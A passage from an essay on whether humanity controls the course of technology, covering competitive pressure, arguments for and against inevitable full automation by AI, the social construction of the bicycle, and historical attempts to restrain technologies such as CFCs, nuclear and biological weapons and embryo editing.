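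Competitive pressure often works before anyone has lost anything. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel rather than crash planes to find the bad ones, and governments likewise imagine a war they might lose and modernise in advance. This makes Dafoe's mechanism hard to observe. A historian who reads the minutes of a cabinet meeting will find ministers with ideas and ambitions, and may conclude that competition played no part in their decisions.

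Dafoe thinks this explains a long-running disagreement among scholars. Those who study a single invention closely tend to find many choices, while those who study centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. He compares them to scientists studying water, who would be wrong to dismiss the Moon's effect on tides just because wind and thrown stones explain ripples. Similarly, people may have a lot of choice about technology in one place over a few years, but very little across the world over centuries. Japan, for example, gave up firearms for roughly two hundred years, until American steamships arrived in 1853.

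The mechanism applies only where groups compete and a technology gives a considerable advantage. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks fear of falling behind a rival still strongly influences domestic politics. Competition also removes losers but can leave more than one kind of winner. For example, humans have two eyes and most spiders have eight, and both have survived.

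The mechanism depends above all on groups deciding separately. If they could bind themselves to a common decision, they could refuse a technology without falling behind a rival that had adopted it.

### Ten developers

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose ten developers are able to build a dangerous AI system, and each has a 90% chance of refraining this year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refrain is

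0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so somebody will probably build the system, even though each developer probably won't. A developer who becomes certain to refrain raises the chance only to 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. She has some influence over the outcome, but nothing like control.

Now suppose the ten developers sign an agreement to follow a single joint decision, with inspections to check that they do. The joint decision also has a 90% chance of being "refrain". Each developer is as likely to refrain as before, but the chance that all ten refrain rises from 35% to 90%, because they now all do the same thing.

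| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that nobody builds the system this year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers decide independently | 0.9¹⁰ | 0.35 |
| One is certain to refrain, nine decide independently | 0.9⁹ | 0.39 |
| Seven follow a joint decision, three decide independently | 0.9 × 0.9³ | 0.66 |
| All ten follow a joint decision | 0.9 | 0.90 |

Determinists can reply that this is only a delay. If the same odds apply every year, somebody will build the system after about a year and a half on average without an agreement, and after ten years with one. They are right that an agreement with a constant yearly risk of failure will almost certainly fail eventually. But it could last much longer if the risk fell over time, perhaps because the developers came to trust the inspectors or found a safer way to get the same benefits.

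The numbers are invented, and real developers are not independent. If they all read the same alarming research, they might all refrain without agreeing to. If one starts to build, the others may hurry to catch up. The example shows only that each developer's willingness is a poor guide to the outcome, which also depends on how their choices are connected.

Even people who want to coordinate those choices don't always hope to stop the technology. Rodriguez and Cox introduce a podcast interview, recorded in July 2026, about a plan for the United States and China to agree to slow AI development. The plan aims to spread power over AI widely and keep the transition reversible, but it would leave only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

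### Mechanize's argument that full automation is inevitable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. They think people imagine humanity as a ship's captain when it is more like "a roaring stream flowing into a valley". In their view, barriers may delay the stream, but it will still reach the valley floor.

Besides simultaneous inventions, Barnett and colleagues point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had been separate from his for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, rectangular street grids and officials who collected taxes. They infer from such similarities that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

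They then consider technologies that people have restrained. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they could use coal and gas instead. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, so many countries built them. Human cloning looks like an exception, but they think it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

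On their view, AI is such a technology, because a machine could in principle do any task. They expect AI that replaces people to outcompete AI that helps them, because a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, while a vacuum cleaner needs someone in the room to use it. They argue that a country that refused to automate would fall far behind, so the only choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. They also welcome full automation, mainly for the wealth and medical cures they expect from it, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

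The example of the rooms shows that full automation would be cheaper once the robots were good enough, but not that every country would have to allow it. A hotel in Copenhagen competes mostly with other hotels in Copenhagen, and a Danish law could bind them all. The argument is stronger for goods that countries trade, and strongest for weapons.

Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, objects that the essay starts by claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, then retreats to a narrower claim about technologies with a decisive advantage. He also calls the position unfalsifiable, because whether people develop a technology becomes the test of whether its advantage was decisive. Barnett and colleagues could avoid this by specifying in advance how large an advantage counts as decisive, but they haven't. Their treatment of cloning makes the problem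 worse, since a country with many copies of its best scientists might gain an enormous advantage.

Drago also gives examples of societies that didn't take the efficient path, such as the Aztecs, who put wheels on toys but not on carts. His best example is renewable energy, which for a long time could not compete with fossil fuels. Governments subsidised it, production grew, and it became cheap enough to compete. Barnett and colleagues treat a substitute as something a society either has or lacks, but solar power shows that people can deliberately create one.

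Drago wants to do the same for AI by developing systems that help people instead of replacing them. He argues that such tools will have more individual customers, so their makers will learn faster. But electricity from a solar panel is the same as electricity from coal, while an AI system that has to wait for a person may be a worse product than one that doesn't. Drago also relied on the poor quality of AI agents in 2025, and agents have become much better since. He admits he can't guarantee his approach will work.

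He is also optimistic because few people are able to push AI forward, so their choices count. He points to Mechanize's recruiting as a sign of this, and thinks people who believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit. That is unfair, since people can recruit to speed up something that is coming anyway. But this does mean the timing is still open, and Barnett and colleagues accept that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible.

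Other critics object that the essay takes humanity's present lack of coordination for granted. They argue that if people built better institutions and better tools for reaching agreement, civilisation could become more like a single agent and choose among technologies. In the example of the ten developers, this would mean moving from the first row of the table towards the last. Past successes such as the eradication of smallpox show that this can happen, but at least some participants in each lacked a strong reason to cheat. The critics describe a race between better coordination and full automation, and they do not know which will come first.

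Even when the eventual outcome is fixed, there can be a lot to decide about how to reach it. *Water Above the Ocean* compares several British possessions that were all likely to become independent at some point. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India independence displaced millions of people and hundreds of thousands died. How independence came about would have mattered to the people who lived through it.

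### Control without alternatives

Even if the path of technology is fixed, people might still control it. Some philosophers think people can control what they do even when they couldn't do anything else. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise, from guidance control, which doesn't.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the musician Frank Zappa playing the banjo. A demon wants him to play and will take over his mind if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa never does, so the demon never acts. Zappa could not have avoided playing, but he plays for his own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza would say that he has guidance control, because the process in his mind that led him to play responds to reasons. Without the demon, the same process would have led him to pick up a guitar if Jimi Hendrix had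 asked him to. The process must also be his own, which excludes hypnosis, for example.

A country could be in the same position. Its parliament debates a railway for two years, listens to the objections and approves it. It would have refused if the surveyors had found the ground too soft. In that case, unknown to its members, a neighbouring country would have invaded and built the railway anyway. The parliament still guided the decision, even though the railway was inevitable.

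Unlike the idle demon, real competitors usually exert pressure, and AI company directors who keep building only because of their rivals are acting under it. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher who devised the first examples of this kind, compared two drug addicts who cannot resist the drug. One wishes that the craving did not move him, and the other is content that it does. On Frankfurt's theory, only the second, willing addict takes the drug of his own free will. The reluctant directors resemble the unwilling addict, while Barnett and colleagues, who would be glad to see full automation, resemble the willing one. If so, inevitability would not by itself relieve Barnett and colleagues of responsibility for hastening full automation. Drago likewise insists that incentives are no excuse.

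Critics of Frankfurt ask what follows if the drug itself made the addict willing. The same question applies to a society that has come to want what its technology provides, which Winner calls reverse adaptation.

Guidance control applies fairly well to parliaments and companies, which have procedures for considering reasons and acting on them, but badly to humanity as a whole, which has no such procedure. Competition among societies is no replacement, because it responds to wealth and military strength but not to most other reasons, such as the poor health of early farmers.

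Another difference is that Fischer and Ravizza wanted to explain when people are morally responsible, whereas people who warn about AI want to know whether they can still get a different outcome. Zappa deserves credit for his playing, but he couldn't have stopped if his fingers had started to bleed. Dennett's definition of control requires being able to bring about whichever state one wants, so by that definition Zappa doesn't control whether he plays. So if technology follows a fixed path, people may be responsible for what they build without controlling whether it gets built.

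### What determinism would leave

Even if the course of technology were completely fixed, people could still control a particular system. Perhaps someone was bound to invent the car, but drivers can still brake. Competition could make this control expensive to use, however. A company may be able to switch off its AI but know that doing so would bankrupt it within a month. Since Chin and colleagues count only what people would actually do, they would say the off switch gives this company little control.

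If the course of technology is completely fixed, nobody has ever controlled it, and nobody can lose that control to AI. The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a single company or country usually can't keep a very useful technology out of the world for good. People can still change when it arrives, what form it takes and sometimes what comes before it. To refuse it altogether, enough of them would have to bind themselves to a common decision. Heilbroner thought determinism was a problem of a particular period, in which the means of guiding technology were "still rudimentary". On that view, the course of technology is out of control because existing institutions can't guide it well enough, and people could build better ones.

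How much control people have over the future depends mostly on how far technology determines the form of society. Even if nuclear weapons were inevitable, nuclear war was not. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Full automation might determine more about society than the steam-mill did, because it could determine whether most people work at all. But it would not determine who owned the machines, or whether people without jobs were rich or destitute.

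## Whether social groups shape technology, and whether shaping is control

Even a technology that was bound to arrive can take many forms. The sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argued that no technology has a single best design, and that the design people end up with depends on which groups care about it and what they want from it. Their approach, the social construction of technology (SCOT), directly challenges determinism and may seem to prove that people control technology.

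### How the bicycle got its shape

In SCOT, a "relevant social group" is a set of people, organised or not, who attach the same meaning to an object. Different groups can attach different meanings to the same object, which leads to different designs. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretive flexibility. Closure comes when the groups consider their problems solved and stop arguing. The design then becomes stable, and people take it for granted.

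Their main example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual kind was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so each full turn moved the rider forward by one circumference of the wheel. At one turn a second, a rider would go about 11.5 km/h on a 40-inch wheel and 16 km/h on a 56-inch one. "Young men of means and nerve" rode high-wheelers for sport, and makers built them with bigger and bigger front wheels.

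Women and older men thought the same machine was dangerous. The rider sat almost directly above the front wheel, so hitting a large stone could throw him over the handlebars. Women also faced disapproval. An advice column of 1885 told a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful", and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Other people disliked bicycles altogether, and some threw stones at riders or pushed sticks into their wheels.

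Some makers responded to the demand for safety by lowering the front wheel and moving the saddle back. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a chain to the rear wheel, as bicycles do now, but it sold badly. Others simply announced that they had solved the problem, a move Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure. An advertisement for the Facile, a shorter high-wheeler, promised "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that its height and the rider's forward position were still hazards.

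Low wheels had their own drawback, vibration, and Dunlop promoted the air tyre as a cure for it. Sporting cyclists were not interested, because vibration didn't bother them on their high wheels. The public laughed at the "sausage tyre", and most engineers thought it ugly and likely to slip on muddy roads. Then someone fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed until it outpaced all its rivals. Soon high-wheelers needed a considerable head start against bicycles with air tyres, and before long every serious racer used them.

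The sporting cyclists accepted the air tyre because it helped them go faster, although nobody had persuaded them that vibration mattered. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. By 1898, after nineteen years of competing designs, everyone understood a "safety bicycle" to have low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

A determinist could reply that the safety bicycle won because it was better. With a chain, a small wheel can turn twice for each turn of the pedals, so a 28-inch wheel goes as fast as the old 56-inch one and the rider doesn't have as far to fall. How fast an air tyre rolls also doesn't depend on what any social group agrees. This is a fair objection to the idea that groups can choose any design they like. But people still had to decide what counted as better, and Pinch and Bijker point out that a racetrack may be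 a poor guide to ordinary roads. Inventing the air tyre wasn't enough either. According to the Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre*, a Scottish inventor had patented one in 1845, about forty years before Dunlop.

### Who got what they wanted

The bicycle's design could have turned out differently, but that doesn't show that anyone controlled it. A hurricane could also have taken a different path, and nobody controls hurricanes. Finding out whether anyone controlled the design requires comparing what each group wanted with what it got.

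| Group | What it wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Young sporting riders | Speed, on a machine that took nerve | More speed, on a machine that took less nerve |
| Women and older men | A bicycle they could ride safely | One, after about twenty years |
| Dunlop and his allies | A cure for vibration | Success, largely because the tyre was fast |
| Most engineers | A graceful machine that did not slip | The air tyre |
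| Opponents of cycling | No bicycles | Many more bicycles |

Most of these groups influenced the design, but none could have brought about whatever design it wanted. Women came closest, since they got a bicycle they could ride, and by 1890 makers were adapting safety bicycles for them. But they were partly lucky, since the air tyre caught on because racers wanted speed. If the tyre had been slow, women might have had to make do with springs in the frame, which several makers were selling.

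Each manufacturer controlled the design of its own models, within the limits of its workshop, but could not decide what people would mean by "bicycle" twenty years later.

The bicycle is also an easy case for SCOT, because no country risked conquest by choosing the wrong design. A close study of one invention over twenty years finds plenty of choice, as Dafoe would expect.

### Missile guidance

Weapons are a harder test of whether social groups shape technology. Ballistic missiles became steadily more accurate during the Cold War. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *Inventing Accuracy* that this trend was neither natural nor inevitable, although many people assumed it was just what happens as technology improves.

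The accuracy a missile needs depends on its purpose. A nuclear warhead that lands a mile off target will still devastate a city but may leave an underground missile silo intact. Officers who wanted to destroy the enemy's missiles therefore had a strong reason to pay for accuracy, while those who wanted only to deter an attack by threatening cities had much less reason to. Airliners used related guidance technology, and once it was accurate enough to guide a plane across an ocean, suppliers concentrated on cost and reliability instead. MacKenzie also thinks technological trends are partly self-fulfilling, because engineers who expect a trend to continue work hard to keep up with it.

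The missile case is closer to control than anything in the bicycle case. The people who wanted accurate missiles set a goal, tested the missiles, corrected the errors and largely succeeded. But they controlled only the missiles' accuracy, which was meant to make their country safer. Soviet engineers were improving their missiles too, and neither side could determine by itself whether more accurate missiles would make a war less likely.

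### Why old systems are harder to change

The historian Thomas Hughes studied large systems such as electricity supply. *Momentum*, an essay on his theory, describes these systems as networks of people and devices. Hughes thought society can shape such a system fairly easily while it is young, but that the system gains "technological momentum" as it grows. Engineers build careers on it, companies buy machines that are useless for anything else, and customers arrange their lives around it.

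One of his examples is the German chemical company BASF. During the First World War it expanded its plants for making ammonia under high pressure, which the army needed for explosives. After the war it had expensive equipment and many specialists in high-pressure chemistry, so it looked for another use for them and settled on making petrol from coal. This turned out to cost far more than ordinary petrol, and in 1933 IG Farben, the conglomerate BASF had joined, agreed a guaranteed price with the Nazi government, an outcome nobody had intended when BASF expanded the ammonia plants.

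Momentum differs from determinism because people can still redirect the system with enough effort. Hughes (1991) writes in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* that anyone who wants to preside over technological change has to master social, political and economic factors as well as technical ones. But redirecting a system gets harder just as people find out what needs to change, as in Winner's example of children and television.

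Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, is more hopeful. He says there is no privileged moment for democratic control, because people can always reopen a settled design if they put in enough work. The history of the mountain bike supports his view. In the 1970s, riders in California put together heavy bicycles with fat tyres for racing down mountain tracks, and the industry copied them. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* uses this case to question how stable Pinch and Bijker's stable designs are. But the work required varies enormously, from a few enthusiasts redesigning a bicycle with welding equipment to a country spending decades and a great deal of public money to replace its electricity grid.

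### Winner's objections

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993), Winner argued, among other criticisms of SCOT, that sociologists who look for the groups that shaped a technology will miss the people who had no chance to shape it. His earlier study of the mechanical tomato harvester provides an example. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which suited large growers and had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. A sociologist who interviewed everyone involved in the design might still have missed the farmworkers who lost those jobs.

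He also complained that SCOT explains where technologies come from but not what they do to people afterwards. The harvester continued to affect people after its design became stable. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600 in roughly a decade, and those who had gone out of business could not easily return.

Aibar replies that constructivists know that groups are unequal and that closure is seldom a democratic agreement. He argues that if some people who aren't engineers can shape a technology, nothing in principle prevents weaker groups from doing so too. He wants to study a technology's consequences together with its design, so that people can influence it while it is still taking shape. He concedes that constructivists had so far paid too little attention to politics.

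His reply successfully defends SCOT as a method, but what is possible "in principle" would not have helped the farmworkers much. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later article on the theory's neglect of power, reports that SCOT's originators have acknowledged the problem. Aibar also says that no key actor has priority in constructing a technology. If that is right, even the winners usually have only influence, not control. In *Democratic Shaping of Technology*, Winner (2021) still thinks a society would have to work for control, by examining each important set of technological possibilities "with scrupulous care".

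### Whether a few people control AI

Critics with similar views object to warnings about losing control to AI. Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, argue that the story of AI out of control gets in the way of discussing how to govern it, and that AI can appear to be beyond control without being an independent entity. They sort views of AI by whether people can control it and whether it carries values:

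| | People can control AI | People cannot control AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI carries no values | Instrumentalism | Determinism |
| AI carries values | Critical theory | Substantialism |

Ellul's view of technique belongs under substantialism. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who had earlier sorted theories of technology in much the same way, belongs under critical theory. His *Critical Constructivism* combines the study of particular designs with criticism of technological civilisation as a whole. The table is useful, but its columns don't show that some people have more control over a technology than others. A company may be able to retrain its model whenever it likes, while the millions who use the model cannot change it.

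Prominent visions of AI can blur the same distinction. In *Recursive Power*, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) compare the ideas surrounding Elon Musk and the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Musk said in 2014 that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", whereas Kelly's book *Out of Control* (1994) welcomed complex systems that nobody directs from above. Both views draw attention to the machine and away from its owners. Musk later co-founded OpenAI and then started another AI company.

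These criticisms suggest a different version of the argument that nobody can lose what they never had. In this version, a few firms and governments control AI now, most people never have, and so the warnings are about those few losing their control. This contradicts Lee's version, because if a few do have control, they have something to lose, and the third premise of the four-step argument is false of them.

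It is also unclear how much the few control. Companies can largely direct their own systems, but their directors may be unable to stop the race they are in. Constructivists have particular reason to doubt that any company controls the course of AI, since on Aibar's account no single actor has priority.

Ordinary people have had some influence too. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested. Some of them had come to think of the model as a companion, while the company saw it as an old product. This is the kind of interpretive flexibility Pinch and Bijker found in the high-wheeler. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, but the company still decided who got it and for how long.

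Whether talk of losing control hides who has power depends on who is speaking. "Humanity is losing control" hides it by implying that a cabinet minister and a farmworker have equal control, when the farmworker has hardly any. California's SB 53 does the opposite by requiring the developers of the most advanced models to report and respond.

People who never controlled a technology can also suffer when the people in charge of it lose control. The residents of Pripyat had no say over the Chernobyl nuclear power station, but nearly 50,000 of them had to leave their homes after its operators lost control of a reactor in April 1986. The Soviet state owned the station, so public ownership did not protect them. Giving the residents a vote on how to run the station might have made it safer, but only if somebody could still control the reactor.

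The constructivist reading therefore changes whose loss of control is at issue, but it doesn't refute the worry. If AI lets five companies make decisions that thousands of employers, editors and officials used to make, those thousands have lost control even though each company still controls its systems. If the companies then lose control of their systems, everyone could be harmed.

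## What past attempts to restrain technology show

Governments have tried to stop or limit several technologies, and the results are evidence of how much control people have over the course of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave a reason to expect such attempts to fail. While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by then "control has become costly and slow".

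But people sometimes know about a technology's dangers early and are still slow to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous when American companies began adding it to petrol in 1923. Within two years, several workers who made the additive had died, and doctors were warning about exhaust fumes. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, didn't stop until 2021.

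The article also rejects the extreme reading of Collingridge, that control is impossible. He thought nuclear power was the clearest case of his dilemma, but its worst accident, at Chernobyl, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may kill some 4,000 more through cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers have evidently kept most reactors within safe limits, though this is control over particular systems, not over the course of technology.

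Collingridge thought people should still try to control technology, and he suggested keeping several options open and preferring technologies that people can correct later. For instance, a country with many small power plants can drop a bad design more cheaply than a country that depends on a few huge plants. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies.

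### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other countries could keep using them. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries only to halve their production of CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every country has ratified the treaty, and production of the gases it covers has fallen by about 99%.

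Chin and colleagues cite the treaty as a control loop on the scale of humanity, and monitoring and correction continued after the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), a UN agency, reports that the loss of ozone in the 2025 hole peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. One good year is weak evidence of recovery, because the hole varies a lot from year to year. Recovery is also slow because the banned chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045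 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica, which is 92 years after the first warning. These dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the next one is due at the end of 2026.

The ozone layer's recovery could still go wrong. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. With fewer instruments, scientists might miss the next illegal source of CFC-11.

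### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 people knew what nuclear weapons could do and only one country had them, so neither half of Collingridge's dilemma applied. That June the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first and refused to surrender its veto. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

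Later attempts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading were more successful. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. The United States also pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. Of the thirty or more countries that considered or started a weapons programme, most gave up, including South Africa, which dismantled the six bombs it had built. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

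The treaty doesn't explain the whole difference between 25 and nine. Kennedy was issuing a warning, and many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. The result also didn't match anyone's goal. The treaty recognised five nuclear states and committed them to work towards disarmament, but four more countries now have nuclear weapons and the world still has about 12,000 warheads, down from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Governments have greatly influenced the spread of nuclear weapons, but they have not controlled it.

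According to *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because countries can copy a technology once it exists. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, since a country that knows how to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) hopes that specialised AI chips could be a similar bottleneck, because only a few companies make them. He proposes legal limits on how much computation anyone may use to train or run an AI system.

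### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969, without waiting for other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons, and nearly 190 countries now belong to it.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments learned the scale of the programme only after a leading Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

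Unlike the Montreal Protocol, this ban has no reliable way of detecting a breach. Scientists can find CFC-11 in the air thousands of kilometres from the factory that released it, whereas a tank for growing anthrax looks much like one for making vaccines. The convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. A member country may therefore be breaking the ban today without anyone else knowing.

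### Heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way of editing genes, appeared in 2012. With it, scientists could realistically edit an embryo so that the resulting person would pass the change on to their children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that doing this would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. Many countries already had laws against it. By 2020 at least 75 prohibited it and none explicitly allowed it.

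In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born the next year. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

The rule against creating children from edited embryos is the kind of early action that Collingridge thought people would rarely know enough to take. It has mostly worked, since hundreds of laboratories could edit an embryo and only three children are known to have been born as a result. But one scientist with a small team was able to break the rule, and nobody can undo his changes to the children's genes. The rule also may not last, as an American start-up, Preventive, raised money in 2025 to research whether embryo editing could be safe.

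Aguirre lists human bioengineering and eugenics, along with nuclear technology and weapons of mass destruction, as areas where humanity has set clear limits. The list is encouraging, but the records in these areas are very different. The limit on eugenics came only after American states had sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws.

### Whether restraint works only when it is cheap

Determinists such as Barnett and colleagues can reply that in these cases people gave up only technologies they had little use for or could replace.

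| Technology | Advantage to users | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Moderate | Few at first, many later | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | For some countries, an ally's weapons | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Nuclear weapons | A ban, with a huge secret breach |
| Heritable genome editing | Small so far | Embryo testing, in most cases | Three known children |

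The reply fits genome editing well. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by having their embryos tested, so they have little need for editing. Their restraint is almost no evidence of what parents would do if editing could make a child much more intelligent.

It fits CFCs less well, because the restraint itself helped produce the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980 and revived it in 1986, when it expected governments to act. Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed in 2016 to limit those too. Carbon News reports that 164 parties have ratified that agreement, which could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

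Nuclear restraint is harder for determinists to explain, since few technologies have offered a greater military advantage. They can point out that West Germany and Japan did not need bombs because the United States protected them. But governments created those alliances, so people can change how much a technology is worth to others. Sweden belonged to no alliance and gave up its programme anyway, although it may have counted on American help in a war.

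The reply explains why Nixon gave up biological weapons, since he had nuclear weapons and advisers who considered germs unreliable. It doesn't explain why the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons, built up its stocks of anthrax and smallpox. A determinist could say that Soviet leaders must have seen a bigger advantage, but without separate evidence that they did, this answer is open to Drago's objection that the theory is unfalsifiable.

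So restraint becomes harder as the advantage grows, but governments can sometimes reduce the advantage. The determinist's reply is most persuasive on profit, because none of the four technologies offered profits anything like those that companies expect from AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds another reason for caution. It finds that societies have had most trouble managing technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, and AI fits that description better than CFCs do.

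### Disputed cases and missing records

Four well-known cases may not be typical. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, and says many of them need much more analysis. One is the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reports that Japanese historians have dismissed one of the most famous cases, Japan's supposed two centuries without firearms, for lack of evidence. The story comes mainly from a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. A decree of 1588 did order villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials mostly cared about who could carry swords. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In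 the Matsumoto domain, villagers had more than 1,000 in 1687, while the warriors had 200. Villagers used them to hunt and to protect their crops from animals. Japan fought few wars in this period and so had little reason to develop better guns, which is different from deciding to give them up.

The electric car is also a doubtful example of restraint. It was popular in American cities around 1900, and Maas attributes its decline to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. But a battery stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, so buyers may simply have wanted to drive further.

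Maas argues that historians are nevertheless likely to underestimate restraint, because a technology that people built leaves more traces than one they decided against. Suppose, for example, that people consider 100 technologies, build 60 and deliberately abandon 40. If records survive for 90% of those built and 25% of those abandoned, a historian will find 54 built and 10 abandoned, and will conclude that people abandoned about 16% of the technologies instead of 40%.

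Collecting cases of restraint can also overstate how often restraint works. Anyone who looks for such cases will find them, and a list of 160 doesn't show how many technologies people tried and failed to stop. Some of the abandoned projects would probably have failed anyway. Violations also leave few records because violators hide them, which is why the ban on biological weapons would have looked like a better example of restraint in 1985 than it does now.

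Records of whole societies can vanish in the same way. In *No True Scotland*, Maas borrows the historian Benjamin Breen's example of wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, that stood near modern Peshawar in the second century. Lightning burned them down, and hardly anyone remembers them now. Maas wants to count such societies as evidence about the paths technology can take, along with others like Cahokia in North America, which had a complex hierarchy but no writing. Determinists may object that these were not proper technological civilisations, but if a society must have writing and stone monuments to count as a civilisation, then all civilisations converge on these features by definition.

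Maas is right that this would be circular, and his cases do count against the idea that technology develops along a single path. They are much weaker evidence that people control its development, because a society can lack a technology without having decided against it. Cahokia had no writing, for example, but as far as anyone knows, nobody there considered it and rejected it.

### The data-centre votes of November 2026

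On 3 November 2026, American voters had an unusual chance to restrain part of the AI industry directly. They voted on 41 local data centre measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, so most voters were probably not thinking about losing control to AI.

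The measures, 21 of them in Ohio, varied in strength. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. That limit would exclude the largest projects. Ballotpedia describes a campus planned for OpenAI and Oracle that would need about 3.5 gigawatts, 140 times the limit. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters gained the right to approve or reject projects costing over $450 million on one site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion campus. Some Illinois measures were only advisory.

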